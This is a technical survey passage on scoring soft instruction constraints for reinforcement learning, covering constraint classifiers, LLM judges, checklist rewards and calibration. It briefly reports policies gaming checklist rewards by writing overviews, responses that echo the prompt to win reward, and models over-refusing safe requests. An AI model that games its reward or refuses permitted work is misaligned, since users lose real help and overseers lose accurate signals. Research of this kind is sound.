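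In every row, the response that satisfies the constraint scores higher than the one that doesn't, and this holds whenever asking for something makes it more likely. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved a general version of this in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. They showed that when two sets of examples each contain some that belong in the other, the learned probability is a strictly increasing function of the true one, so ranking responses by either gives the same order. GRPO benefits directly because it compares responses to the same prompt. However, the gap between the scores is 0.85 in the first row and only 0.34 in the third, whereas a program check always separates a pass from a failure by 1. When a developer averages the scores, soft constraints may unintentionally count for less than hard ones.

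When two 7-billion-parameter policies were trained with this reward, their average reward rose from about 0.55 and leveled off near 0.7. That average also includes hard constraints and some mathematics and science questions, and failures on these lower it. But a ceiling like the one in the second row could be part of the reason the average stayed well below 1.

#### Converting the output

If somebody knows the two rates, the true probability can be recovered. Lu, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets via Surrogate Set Classification*, studied classifiers that learn only which set an example came from, and derived the formula that connects this to the class of the example. For the 90% and 40% case, let $q$ be the probability that a response satisfies the constraint, among responses like those in the training data. The formula reduces to

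$$f \approx 0.14 + 0.55\,q$$

An output of 0.5 then corresponds to a 65% chance that the response satisfies the constraint. Lu and colleagues build the conversion into the last layer of their network, so the network learns the true probability directly.

To find the rates, somebody could label a sample of responses by hand. Menon and colleagues describe a cheaper way that works under extra assumptions, chiefly that some responses are clear successes and others clear failures. The highest and lowest outputs then reveal the rates. In the example, outputs that run from 0.14 to 0.69 could only come from 90% and 40%. The difficulty is that each constraint has its own pair of rates, and a set of several thousand constraints offers only one pair of responses for most of them. Ren and colleagues use the output of the softmax as it is. (Whether such outputs match observed frequencies in practice is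 the question of calibration, which has a section of its own.)

#### Telltale phrases

This assumes responses that satisfy a constraint look alike whichever prompt they came from, which may not be true. In the published example about Kathy and Sue, the response with label 1 says it will introduce a time constraint and later says the constraint adds urgency. These phrases echo the prompt, and a classifier that learned to spot them would predict the label well without checking for a time limit.

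A condolence note that opens with "Here is a warm but formal note" might score well on the same grounds, even if the rest is cold. The proof that the order is safe doesn't cover this case, because two responses that satisfy the constraint equally well could get very different scores. Ren and colleagues report no test for cues like this.

This probability is also an odd choice of reward. During reinforcement learning, the policy always sees the constraint in its prompt, so the event whose probability the classifier learned to estimate is true of every response it scores. The reward is useful only to the extent that responses that look like they were written for the constraint also tend to satisfy it.

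### Checking the labels against people

Ren and colleagues tested the pseudo-labels in two ways. First, they drew 50 groups from the training data, each with one instruction, five constraints and five responses. The prompt for the first response included one constraint, the prompt for the second included two, and so on up to five. Three computer science students ranked the responses by how many constraints each one satisfied, and a majority vote settled disagreements. If the pseudo-labels are right, the students' ranking should follow the number of constraints in the prompts.

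The two orders nearly matched. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 94.0, where 100 is perfect agreement. Each group has 10 pairs, for a total of 500, so a tau of 94 means that about 15 pairs were reversed, if there were no ties. Only 200 of the 500 pairs are neighboring responses like the ones the classifier trains on. The others, such as the first and fifth responses, should be easier to rank. Even if all 15 reversals were among neighbors, more than 92% of the neighboring pairs would be in the right order.

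That strongly supports the claim that adding a constraint makes a response adhere to it more, but it supports the labels more weakly. Ren and colleagues write that their pseudo-labels agree with human preference judgments in over 90% of cases, but a preference between two responses doesn't show whether either one satisfies the constraint. For example, two condolence notes can both be warm and formal, one slightly more so. The students would rank them in the expected order, but labeling the lower-ranked note 0 would still be wrong, because it also satisfies the constraint.

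For the second test, Ren and colleagues had the training data labeled by hand, trained a second classifier on those labels, and kept 10% of the data for testing. The classifier trained on pseudo-labels reached 85.3% accuracy, and the one trained on manual labels reached 86.1%. If the test set held a tenth of the 14,058 examples, the difference is about 11 responses, which could easily be due to chance.

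The significance of this result depends on whether the classifiers were tested against the manual labels or the pseudo-labels, which the description doesn't specify. If they were tested against the manual labels, the result is impressive, because free labels worked about as well as paid ones and most of the remaining errors have other causes, such as the limits of a small model or constraints on which people disagree. If they were tested against the pseudo-labels, the manually trained classifier came out ahead even though it had learned a different standard from the one used to test it.

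The second reading would also limit how noisy the pseudo-labels can be. In the 90% and 40% example, a classifier that judged satisfaction perfectly would disagree with 10% of the positive labels and 40% of the negative ones, or 25% overall. Menon and colleagues' results imply that no classifier could do better under the same assumptions. An error rate of 14.7% would mean that the actual pseudo-labels are cleaner than those in the example, or that the classifier has found telltale phrases.

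### Comparison with judges and preference models

To see how well the finished classifier ranks responses, Ren and colleagues labeled another 100 groups by hand, 50 with four constraints and 50 with five. The responses in each group satisfied anywhere from one constraint to all of them. They compared their classifier with three other scorers:

- QwQ-32B, the reasoning judge from the VerIF experiments, which gave either one verdict for each constraint or a single verdict for the whole instruction
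- IF-Verifier-7B, the small model that Peng and colleagues trained to imitate QwQ's assessments
- a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss

They also used each scorer to train a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, then tested the resulting models on IFEval, CFBench and FollowBench. The IFEval figures use loose scoring at the level of whole prompts. The CFBench and FollowBench figures are strict success rates.

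| Scorer | Kendall's tau, 4 / 5 constraints | Seconds per group, 4 / 5 constraints | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | – | – | 61.7 | 36.0 | 41.7 |
| QwQ-32B, verdict per constraint | 78.0 / 74.8 | 25.3 / 37.1 | 72.5 | 46.0 | 51.1 |
| QwQ-32B, single verdict | 76.7 / 73.2 | 23.0 / 35.7 | 69.9 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| IF-Verifier-7B | 58.7 / 61.2 | 5.2 / 7.4 | 69.1 | 41.0 | 41.6 |
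| Bradley–Terry model | 59.3 / 48.8 | 0.3 / 0.4 | 65.6 | 40.0 | 39.4 |
| Constraint classifier | 62.7 / 61.2 | 0.2 / 0.3 | 71.7 | 42.0 | 49.1 |

The classifier is more than 100 times as fast as QwQ, mostly because it reads the text once and outputs a number, while judges such as QwQ write out their reasoning. The Bradley–Terry model works the same way as the classifier and is almost as fast, so most of the speedup doesn't come from the pseudo-labels.

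QwQ is clearly the better judge. On groups with five constraints, its tau of 74.8 means that it puts about 87% of pairs in the human order, compared with 81% for the classifier, again assuming no ties. When QwQ gives a verdict for each constraint, the policy trained with it also scores higher on all three benchmarks. The lead is only 0.8 points on IFEval, or about four prompts, but 4 points on CFBench. Ren and colleagues conclude that their classifier is as effective as QwQ, which seems too generous given the CFBench result. They also write that a policy trained with QwQ does worse than one trained with the classifier, but this is true only when QwQ gives a single verdict, and only on IFEval and FollowBench.

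The two QwQ rows use the same judge, and its agreement with people hardly changes between them, but scoring each constraint separately adds 5.3 points on FollowBench. The classifier beats the single-verdict judge by less, 3.3 points, so its gain there may come more from the separate scores than from the probabilities or the pseudo-labels.

Among the 7-billion-parameter scorers, the classifier produces the best policy on FollowBench by a wide margin. Training with either of the other two doesn't improve the policy on that benchmark. Yet IF-Verifier ties with the classifier in ranking groups of five, so rank agreement doesn't predict very well how the trained policy will perform. With only 50 groups in each test, a difference of three or four points in tau may not mean much.

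The Bradley–Terry model may have done poorly partly because its scores have no zero point and had to be combined with program checks. But its ranking also got much worse with the fifth constraint, so the scale can't be the only problem.

### What each part contributes

Ren and colleagues use the classifier only for soft constraints and check hard ones with programs. The reward for a response is the mean of all its scores. To find out which parts of the method matter, they repeated the distilled model's training, changing one part at a time. Only *Beyond the Trade-off* includes the experiment that turns the classifier's probabilities into 0 or 1.

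| Training | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench | ComplexBench | Collie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 36.0 | 41.7 | 55.2 | 25.2 |
| Full method | 71.7 | 42.0 | 49.1 | 60.7 | 27.0 |
| Classifier also scores hard constraints | 67.5 | 40.0 | 46.7 | 59.0 | 20.1 |
| 0 or 1 instead of probabilities | 69.9 | 41.0 | 47.1 | 58.7 | 26.9 |
| Only prompts with all constraints | 67.7 | 40.0 | 45.5 | 57.7 | 25.1 |

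Removing the program checks hurts the policy most on Collie, a benchmark of constraints built from a formal grammar, many of which involve counting. The policy ends up 5 points below where it started. A classifier that learned to recognize tone and style probably can't count letters or sentences, and training on its scores made the policy worse at counting. On IFEval, the drop is 4.2 points, which is larger than the one Peng and colleagues found when they used QwQ to check the hard constraints, though their policy and data were different.

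Replacing the probabilities with 0-or-1 verdicts lowers scores by about 2 points on IFEval, FollowBench and ComplexBench, and by almost nothing on Collie. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the denser feedback that probabilities give, since they can separate two responses that would both get a 1. The drop is small, though it occurs on all four benchmarks, and each result appears to rest on a single training run. It is also strange that IFEval scores fall as much as those on FollowBench and ComplexBench, because IFEval contains no soft constraints.

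The last row shows results without the shorter prompts in reinforcement learning, so the policy trains only on instructions with all their constraints. This lowers scores on every benchmark by at least as much as giving up probabilities does. The step-by-step prompts therefore help both by providing the pseudo-labels and by giving the policy easier prompts to learn from.

The full method improves other policies too. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 73.8% to 83.0% on IFEval and from 34% to 40% on CFBench. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rose from 82.4% to 85.0% and from 59% to 63% on the same benchmarks, with rewards from a classifier less than a quarter of its size. The prompts alone do not seem to explain the gains, even though GPT-4o wrote their constraints. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the distilled model on QwQ's responses to the same prompts, it gained 1 point on IFEval and scored lower than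 before on CFBench and FollowBench. When the model instead graded its own responses on a general five-point scale, it reached 65.1% on IFEval, compared with 71.7% for the full method.

### The missing instruction

The classifier receives the response and the constraint but not the instruction they belong to. This may be enough to judge whether a tone is "warm but formal", but it clearly isn't enough for some other constraints. The constraint in the Kathy and Sue example requires a time limit on "the role-play", and the classifier has to infer from the response what that role-play is. It could not judge "Use the same tone as the email below" at all without the email.

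Without the instruction, the classifier also can't detect when a response ignores the task. A warm, formal note congratulating the colleague on a promotion could get the same tone score as a proper condolence note. Both responses in a training pair answer the same instruction, so how well they answer it does little to predict the label, and training doesn't push the classifier to consider it. Adding the instruction to the input would let the classifier interpret constraints that refer back to the task, but probably wouldn't make it penalize irrelevant answers unless the training data included some.

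The results so far show little sign of this problem. On WritingBench, which rates the quality of longer pieces of writing out of 10, seven of the eight policies improved by 0.1 to 0.4 points after training. The highest-scoring policy, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, fell from 7.6 to 7.1.

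## Getting a graded score from a general language model judge

Ren and colleagues needed about 14,000 examples to train their classifier, and its input doesn't include the instruction. A general chat model can act as a judge without further training, and its prompt can include the instruction, the response and the constraint. The judge normally answers in words, so developers get a graded score by reading the probability it assigns to the word "yes", sampling several verdicts, or asking it for a rating or a probability.

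### Reading the probability of "yes"

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The developer gives the judge a prompt that ends with a yes-or-no question and stops just before the answer. One pass over the prompt yields the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and the judge never has to write anything. Each word has several spellings ("Yes", "yes", "YES"), and unrelated tokens take up some of the probability. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) therefore adds up the spellings of each word and normalizes:

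$$p = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

For example, a condolence note meant to be "warm but formal" might open with "Hi Tom" and continue in kind, measured sentences. If the judge assigns a total probability of 0.72 to the spellings of "yes", 0.18 to those of "no" and 0.10 to everything else, the score is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80.

Applying $\sigma$ to $\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$ gives the same number, so the arithmetic matches that of Ren and colleagues' classifier. But the classifier learned its two logits from labeled responses, whereas the judge's 0.80 is only the probability that it would write "yes" rather than "no". The judge's score is calibrated only if about 80% of the notes that receive 0.80 are in fact warm but formal.

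This is the cheapest of the four methods, but it requires access to token probabilities. Some commercial services return only the 20 most likely tokens, and others return none. If "no" falls outside the top 20, the score becomes exactly 1. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports that the score can saturate near 1 even with full access.

Normalizing also hides cases in which the judge was not about to answer "yes" or "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.002 and "no" 0.001, the score is 0.67, although the judge would almost certainly have written something else. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) measures how often this happens when small judges choose the better of two responses. The prompt demanded exactly one character, but on a benchmark of technical questions, three Qwen3 judges would still have begun with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49%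 of pairs. When the researchers read the verdict tokens anyway, swapping the order of the two responses reversed the result in 90% of those cases, compared with 47% when the judge could write out its answer. On short instruction-following comparisons, which are closer to constraint checking, the one Qwen3 judge in the published results always began with a verdict.

A yes-or-no question has no response order to swap, but a judge that isn't ready to answer may still favor "yes" or "no" by default. Even a judge that states its verdict first sometimes reaches the opposite one in its explanation. Villuri and colleagues saw this in up to 5.5% of the pairs they checked.

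Some constraints don't apply to a response, such as "if you mention the funeral, give the date" when the note doesn't mention it. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) describes the same problem with safety rules, such as a rule about animal protection applied to a conversation about cybercrime. The judge's answers were unreliable when it could only choose "yes" or "no". Adding another option lowered the probabilities of both words, which showed that the rule was irrelevant.

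### Sampling several verdicts

A developer without access to token probabilities can ask the judge the same question repeatedly and use the share of "yes" answers as the score. If the judge answers "yes" for the condolence note in 6 of 10 samples, the score is 0.6. Sampling also works with judges that reason before they answer. *SLMJury* (2026) notes that models that always reason use up a ten-token budget before giving a verdict, so sampling may be the only one of the two methods that works for them.

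More samples take more compute, and the precision improves slowly. With 10 samples, a share of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.15, so a second round could easily give 0.5 or 0.7. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) recommends starting with three to five votes and finds that repetition mainly removes sampling noise. Repetition therefore can't correct a judge that consistently misunderstands "formal". The paper uses the majority verdict, which reduces the votes to a pass or fail, whereas the share preserves how close the vote was.

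The share also depends on temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 0, the judge always picks its most likely token, so repeating the question should add nothing. A 90% chance of "yes" at temperature 1 falls to about 84% at 1.3. If the judge answers with a single word at temperature 1, the share is a noisy estimate of the token probability, which you could read directly from an open model in one pass.

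### Asking for a number

Judges can also rate a response on a scale, commonly from 0 to 100. For the condolence note, five ratings of 75, 70, 75, 60 and 70 average to 70, or 0.70. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) averages three such ratings per response and uses their spread to measure the judge's consistency, though three identical ratings can all be wrong.

A judge's ratings are coarser than the scale allows. In the safety-rule work, a Llama model asked for a score between 0 and 1 mostly answered 0, 0.5 or 1. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate responses from 0 to 100 at temperature 0. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and two thirds of the comparisons between responses to the same prompt were ties. In a follow-up, Landesberg took 3,662 tied pairs for which the reference labels favored one response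 and asked GPT-5 to compare the two directly. It nearly always chose one, and 78.5% of its choices were correct, so it could often tell apart responses it had rated the same.

Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, recovers some of this information. Suppose a judge rates one note 3 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4, and rates another 3 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4. The most likely rating is 3 for both, but the means are 3.4 and 2.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes this argument for using the mean, and Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested the method in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They computed the mean directly from the token probabilities of the possible ratings. In 92 of 120 comparisons, it predicted which response people preferred more accurately than the most likely rating did. When GPT-4o rated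 single responses from 1 to 9, using the mean raised accuracy on one benchmark from 84% to 88%. A finer scale was not a substitute for averaging, since GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied slightly more often with 99 levels than with 9.

A rating usually measures how well the response meets the constraint, while the probability of "yes" measures how likely the judge is to call the constraint satisfied. A rating of 70 therefore doesn't mean a 70% probability. For example, a judge could rate a note 60 because it is only moderately warm and still give "yes" a probability of 0.95.

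### Asking for a probability

Finally, the developer can ask the judge for the probability directly. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) has the judge answer true or false and state its confidence from 0 to 100, with a rubric that explains what the levels mean. In one version, the judge must argue for both answers before it decides. If it answers true to "the note is warm but formal" with 85% confidence, the score is 0.85. If it answers false with the same confidence, the natural conversion gives 0.15.

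Asking the judge to state a probability takes one short generation, or a longer one if the judge argues both sides. It works with closed models that don't reveal token probabilities. However, the judge writes a number such as 85 as text, the same way it writes a rating, so the number can be just as coarse. In pairwise choices, Landesberg found stated probabilities better calibrated than token probabilities.

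Here are the illustrative scores for the condolence note:

| Method | Output for the note | Score | Cost per constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | "yes" 0.72, "no" 0.18 | 0.80 | One pass, no text |
| Vote share | 6 "yes", 4 "no", each after reasoning | 0.60 | Ten generations with reasoning |
| Averaged rating | 75, 70, 75, 60, 70 | 0.70 | Five short generations |
| Stated probability | "True", confidence 85 | 0.85 | One generation |

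With a cut-off of 0.75, the note would pass under two methods and fail under the other two. A developer who switches methods partway through a project would need to choose the cut-off again.

### Why reasoning changes the score

The largest disagreements arise when the judge reasons first. One line of reasoning might dwell on "Hi Tom" and conclude that the note is too casual. Another might focus on the measured sentences and conclude that it is formal enough. If $z$ stands for a line of reasoning, the overall probability of a "yes" is an average over all of them:

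$$P(\text{yes}) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(\text{yes} \mid z)$$

The token probability after one line of reasoning $z$ is only $P(\text{yes} \mid z)$. The reasoning usually contains the conclusion already, so this probability is close to 0 or 1. Sampling several verdicts, each with new reasoning, estimates the whole sum over $z$.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) measured the probability that a judge, gpt-oss-120b, assigned to its fact-checking verdicts. The judge wrote its reasoning before each verdict, and across 279 responses the probability of the verdict it gave was never below 0.99998. However, verdicts from the same model on another hosting service, with the same prompt and no random sampling, differed on 22% of the claims. The probability therefore showed how firmly the verdict followed from the reasoning, not how likely the judge was to reach it again.

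Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) had already averaged scores over lines of reasoning in *Generative Verifiers*. They fine-tuned Gemma models to check solutions to math problems and answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The simple version scores a solution by the probability of "yes" as the immediate answer. The reasoning version first writes out a check of the solution, and averages the probability of "yes" over 32 separate checks.

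Averaging probabilities is more precise than counting votes when individual checks are uncertain, because an uncertain check can contribute 0.6 instead of a full vote. However, the checks may show little uncertainty. Two of the published examples, both incorrect solutions, have scores of 0.438 and 0.2498, which are almost exactly 14/32 and 8/32, as near-certain votes would produce. In the first example, the check printed in the paper correctly answers "No", but the score implies that about 14 of the 32 checks answered "Yes". The token probability from a single check would probably have been near 0 or near 1, depending on chance.

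For mathematics, reasoning was well worth the extra computation. Choosing among a model's solutions with the reasoning verifier raised the share of grade-school problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. The simple verifier did about as well as an ordinary classifier, or slightly better. The trained Gemma verifiers also beat Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model used as a judge without special training.

Explaining before rating may help a judge less with the quality of a text than with the correctness of a calculation. When Wang and colleagues asked judges for a brief explanation before the rating, the spread of GPT-4o's ratings on one benchmark shrank by more than half. With mean ratings, leaving out the explanation gave better accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons. A judge may only find a wrong step in a calculation by working through it, whereas explaining the tone of a text can commit the judge to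 one impression among several. But Wang and colleagues used a single explanation each time, so their result doesn't show that averaging over many explanations would also do worse. VerIF is evidence that reasoning can help, because a reasoning judge produced better policies there than a larger judge that didn't reason.

### Rule-Based Rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used token probabilities as a training reward at OpenAI. They wanted a chat model to refuse unsafe requests politely and to answer safe ones. They split the desired behavior into simple propositions, such as "Response contains a short apology", instead of asking a judge to grade the whole response. A grader model answered yes or no to each proposition, and the probabilities of the "yes" and "no" tokens gave $\phi_i$, an estimate of how likely proposition $i$ was to be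 true.

The total reward adds these estimates to the score of an ordinary preference reward model:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{preference}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

The sum also includes probabilities for combined categories such as "ideal", which the researchers calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions. To find the weights $w_i$, they generated four responses of known quality for each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request the model should refuse, these might be a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one response with the forbidden content. The fitting procedure penalizes every pair in which the better response's total reward isn't at least 1 higher. Because it uses the total reward, it can choose weights large enough to outweigh a preference model that scores the worse response higher. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few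 weights.

People labeled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to refine the grader's prompts. On that set, the largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly, and the smallest 43.8%. Policies trained with smaller graders also refused more safe requests.

In a human evaluation, the model trained with these rewards avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and refused 3.0% of the safe requests. A model trained on human safety ratings never produced unsafe content but refused about 15% of the safe requests. The first model had an F1 score, which combines the rates of avoiding unsafe content and not refusing safe requests, of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for the second. A model trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8, so the gain over that baseline was much smaller.

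The propositions came from a fixed safety policy, so Mu and colleagues could test and refine the prompt for each one. Nobody knows the constraints in user instructions in advance, so the list has to be written automatically.

### Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) introduces Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), which uses a separate checklist for each of 130,000 instructions from real conversations. Four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters answer each instruction, producing responses of varying quality. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then examines these responses and writes a checklist of yes-or-no questions covering the ways a response could fail. It gives each question an importance weight from 0 to 100.

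The simpler alternative is to generate the checklist from the instruction alone. In a blind comparison on 50 instructions, the researchers preferred the checklists based on candidate responses 56% of the time and the instruction-only ones 38%. Training with the candidate-based checklists also gave better results on IFEval (77.3% against 74.3%) and FollowBench (75.3% against 72.8%), but the two methods were about equal on InFoBench.

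Early policies sometimes exploited the checklists by writing a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself, presumably because an overview can touch on every item. The researchers then added the same criterion to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. It requires the response to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a tone that suits the context.

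#### Scoring and training

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two responses to each instruction. The 72-billion-parameter model, as the judge, rates each response from 0 to 100 on every checklist item. It gives 25 ratings per item at a temperature of 1.3, and their average is the item's score. The judge's prompt includes the instruction and describes what ratings of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 mean. For example, 75 means the response is acceptable but could be slightly better, so the score measures how well a response meets the item, not the probability that it does.

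If the model is confident that code can check an item exactly, it also writes a program. A pass counts as 100 and a failure as 0, and the researchers average this with the judge's score. Suppose an 83-word condolence note breaks its 80-word limit, but the judge, which counts poorly, gives it 90 for length. The item then scores 45, even though the exact check gave it 0. Averaging can also help correct a program's mistake. In one published example, the program for "Is the generated text in Spanish?" gave 100 to a garbled string of words from several languages, while the judge's average over the checklist was 0.

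The researchers then average each response's item scores, weighted by importance. They keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item, mark the higher-scoring response as preferred, and train the policy with direct preference optimization. This method makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other, without sampling new responses during training. Unlike GRPO, it uses only the order of the two scores, but graded scores still help break ties and select which pairs to keep.

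Selecting pairs by the difference in total score worked about as well as the other filter, but discarding 90% of the pairs made the results much worse with either one.

#### Results on five benchmarks

The comparison includes two leading preference reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. That judge also gave 25 ratings per response, using a nearly identical prompt. The IFEval and FollowBench figures are the percentage of responses that meet all constraints (with loose scoring on IFEval), and the InFoBench figures are the percentage of requirements met. The Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval figures are win rates on general requests.

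| Source of feedback | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without checklist | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist feedback | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

RLCF is the only method that improved the policy on all five benchmarks. Its advantage is clearest on the benchmarks with explicit constraints. Skywork did better on general requests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. RLCF's gain on IFEval shrinks from 2.3 points to 0.1 with strict scoring, although the other methods in the table fell by at least 2 points on that measure.

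The judge without a checklist is the most informative comparison because it used the same model and the same number of ratings. Training with it made the policy worse on all five benchmarks, though only by 0.3 points on Arena-Hard. Averaging 25 ratings from a vague question evidently doesn't replace asking specific questions. When the request was to translate a greeting into Spanish, this judge gave 100 to both the correct translation and the garbled string.

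RLCF also used programs, but it still led without them, scoring 73.8% on FollowBench compared with 70.3% for the judge without a checklist. With programs and no judge, it scored 73.6%. On style constraints, which are mostly soft, removing the programs made almost no difference (91.3% against 90.7%).

The method worked less well on a base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. On FollowBench, that model met all constraints 51.7% of the time after RLCF and 55.8% after imitating example conversations.

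#### The cost of 25 samples

Scoring the responses took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, while training the policy took about three. Viswanathan and colleagues repeated the process with fewer ratings per item:

| Ratings per item | Scoring time |
|---|---|
| 3 | 32 hours |
| 5 | 40 hours |
| 10 | 72 hours |
| 25 | 92 hours |

The number of ratings made little difference on IFEval and InFoBench. On FollowBench, using fewer than 25 ratings gave less consistent gains, with clear losses on content and situation constraints. The researchers suggest that noisy scores are good enough for most constraints but not for difficult, ambiguous ones.

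Much of this computation may be unnecessary. The 25 ratings estimate the mean of a distribution that the model has already computed. They don't reflect different lines of reasoning, because the prompt tells the judge to return only a number. Wang and colleagues calculate such a mean directly from the token probabilities, which are available here because the judge is an open model. A two-digit rating may span more than one token, which complicates the calculation, but a scale from 0 to 9 would avoid that.

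### Later work

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) extended generative verifiers beyond mathematics. Its verifier compares a response with a reference answer, and reinforcement learning uses the verifier's confidence directly as the reward. The researchers trained the verifier without written step-by-step checks. This approach doesn't apply directly to tone, because a text such as a condolence note has no reference answer.

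*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the token method to one checklist criterion at a time. A small judge model takes the question, the response and the criterion as input, and the difference between its log-probabilities for "Yes" and "No" is converted to a score from 0 to 1. The paper compares this with having the judge write out a verdict, which requires a separate generation for each criterion.

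Villuri and colleagues tested only open models of up to 8 billion parameters because the leading commercial judges don't expose the numbers they needed. Stated confidence and repeated sampling can still be used with those judges, but both require generating text for every score.

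## What the probability means and how well it matches outcomes

The same condolence note scored between 0.60 and 0.85, depending on which of the four ways was used to question the judge. A developer has to decide what the score should mean before testing which way is most accurate. A score of 0.7 for "formal tone" could mean that the note has a 70% chance of meeting a definite standard, that 70% of readers would call it formal, or that its tone is 70% of the way from casual to formal.

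### Three readings of one score

Suppose a company's style guide counts a letter as formal only if it addresses the recipient by surname. A note opens with "Dear Kelly" and continues in plain, courteous sentences. Kelly could be a first name or a surname, and a judge that knows nothing about the staff might put the chance of a surname at 30%. Nine out of ten readers still call the tone formal, and on average readers rate its formality at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. The note's score is therefore 0.3 if it means the chance that the note meets the style guide's rule, 0.9 if it means the share of readers who call the note formal, and 0.6 if it means how formal the note is.

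Checking a staff directory would turn the 0.3 into 0 or 1, but polling another thousand readers would only measure the 0.9 more precisely, because the readers disagree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call uncertainty "epistemic" if more knowledge could remove it and "aleatoric" if it comes from ambiguity in the input. The 0.6 may involve no uncertainty, since every reader could agree on it.

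Real ratings also show the difference between the share of readers who consider a sentence formal and how formal they rate it on average. Pavlick and Tetreault (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Formality in Online Communication*, had five people rate each sentence from −3 (very informal) to 3 (very formal). "You should try herbal peppermint tea" got −1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. A sentence telling a governor that somebody deserved to go to hell got −3, −2, 0, −1 and 3. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the averages are close, at 0.5 for the tea sentence and 0.4 for the governor sentence. But if a rating of 0 counts as formal enough, 80% of raters accept the tea sentence and only 40% accept the governor sentence. If only ratings above 0 count, 20% accept each. A constraint such as "formal tone" doesn't define that cutoff, so each reader has to choose one.

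Some readers may not have a definite answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) considers raters who find both "yes" and "no" reasonable, which doesn't show when they must choose one. A 70% share of "yes" answers could therefore come from readers with firm, opposite views or from readers who all found both answers reasonable.

In work on checklists, "calibrated" sometimes refers to another quantity. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, estimate the probability that graders can apply a criterion consistently. If all judges agree on 8 of 10 responses, the estimate is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75. The estimate would also rise if the judges unanimously rejected every response, so it doesn't measure whether a response meets the criterion.

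### How much readers disagree about tone

People often disagree about whether a sentence is formal, so it matters whether a score means the share of readers who would call it formal or the chance that it is formal as a matter of fact. If readers nearly always agreed about tone, that share would be close to 0 or 1, and the distinction would hardly matter. *Inter-rater Agreement on Sentence Formality* (Lahiri and Lu, 2011) describes an earlier experiment in which two people labeled sentences as formal or informal without instructions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.16 for blog sentences and 0.02 for news sentences.

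Lahiri and Lu then had two students rate 500 sentences from 1 to 5. Kappa rose to 0.16 for news but hardly changed for blogs. Another measure of agreement, which gives partial credit for near misses, reached 0.58 over all the sentences. Part of the disagreement seems to have come from different standards, since one student gave many sentences a 4 and the other gave almost as many a 2.

Averages over several readers are more stable. In *SQUINKY! A Corpus of Sentence-level Formality, Informativeness, and Implicature* (2015), the mean ratings of crowd workers correlated strongly with those of Lahiri and Lu's students, except on news. Pavlick and Tetreault measured the reliability of their five-person averages on a scale where 1 is perfect. They found 0.83 for emails (the genre closest to a condolence note), 0.79 for answers on a question forum, 0.58 for blogs and 0.39 for news. The news sentences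 also varied least in formality, which lowers the reliability score for the same amount of disagreement.

One reader's verdict thus doesn't predict another's well, but the average verdict is fairly stable for a given text. This is a good reason to treat the share of readers who say the text meets a soft constraint as the correct answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) takes this approach in a competition where systems predict the proportion of annotators who chose each label, such as "ironic" or "not ironic" for a reply.

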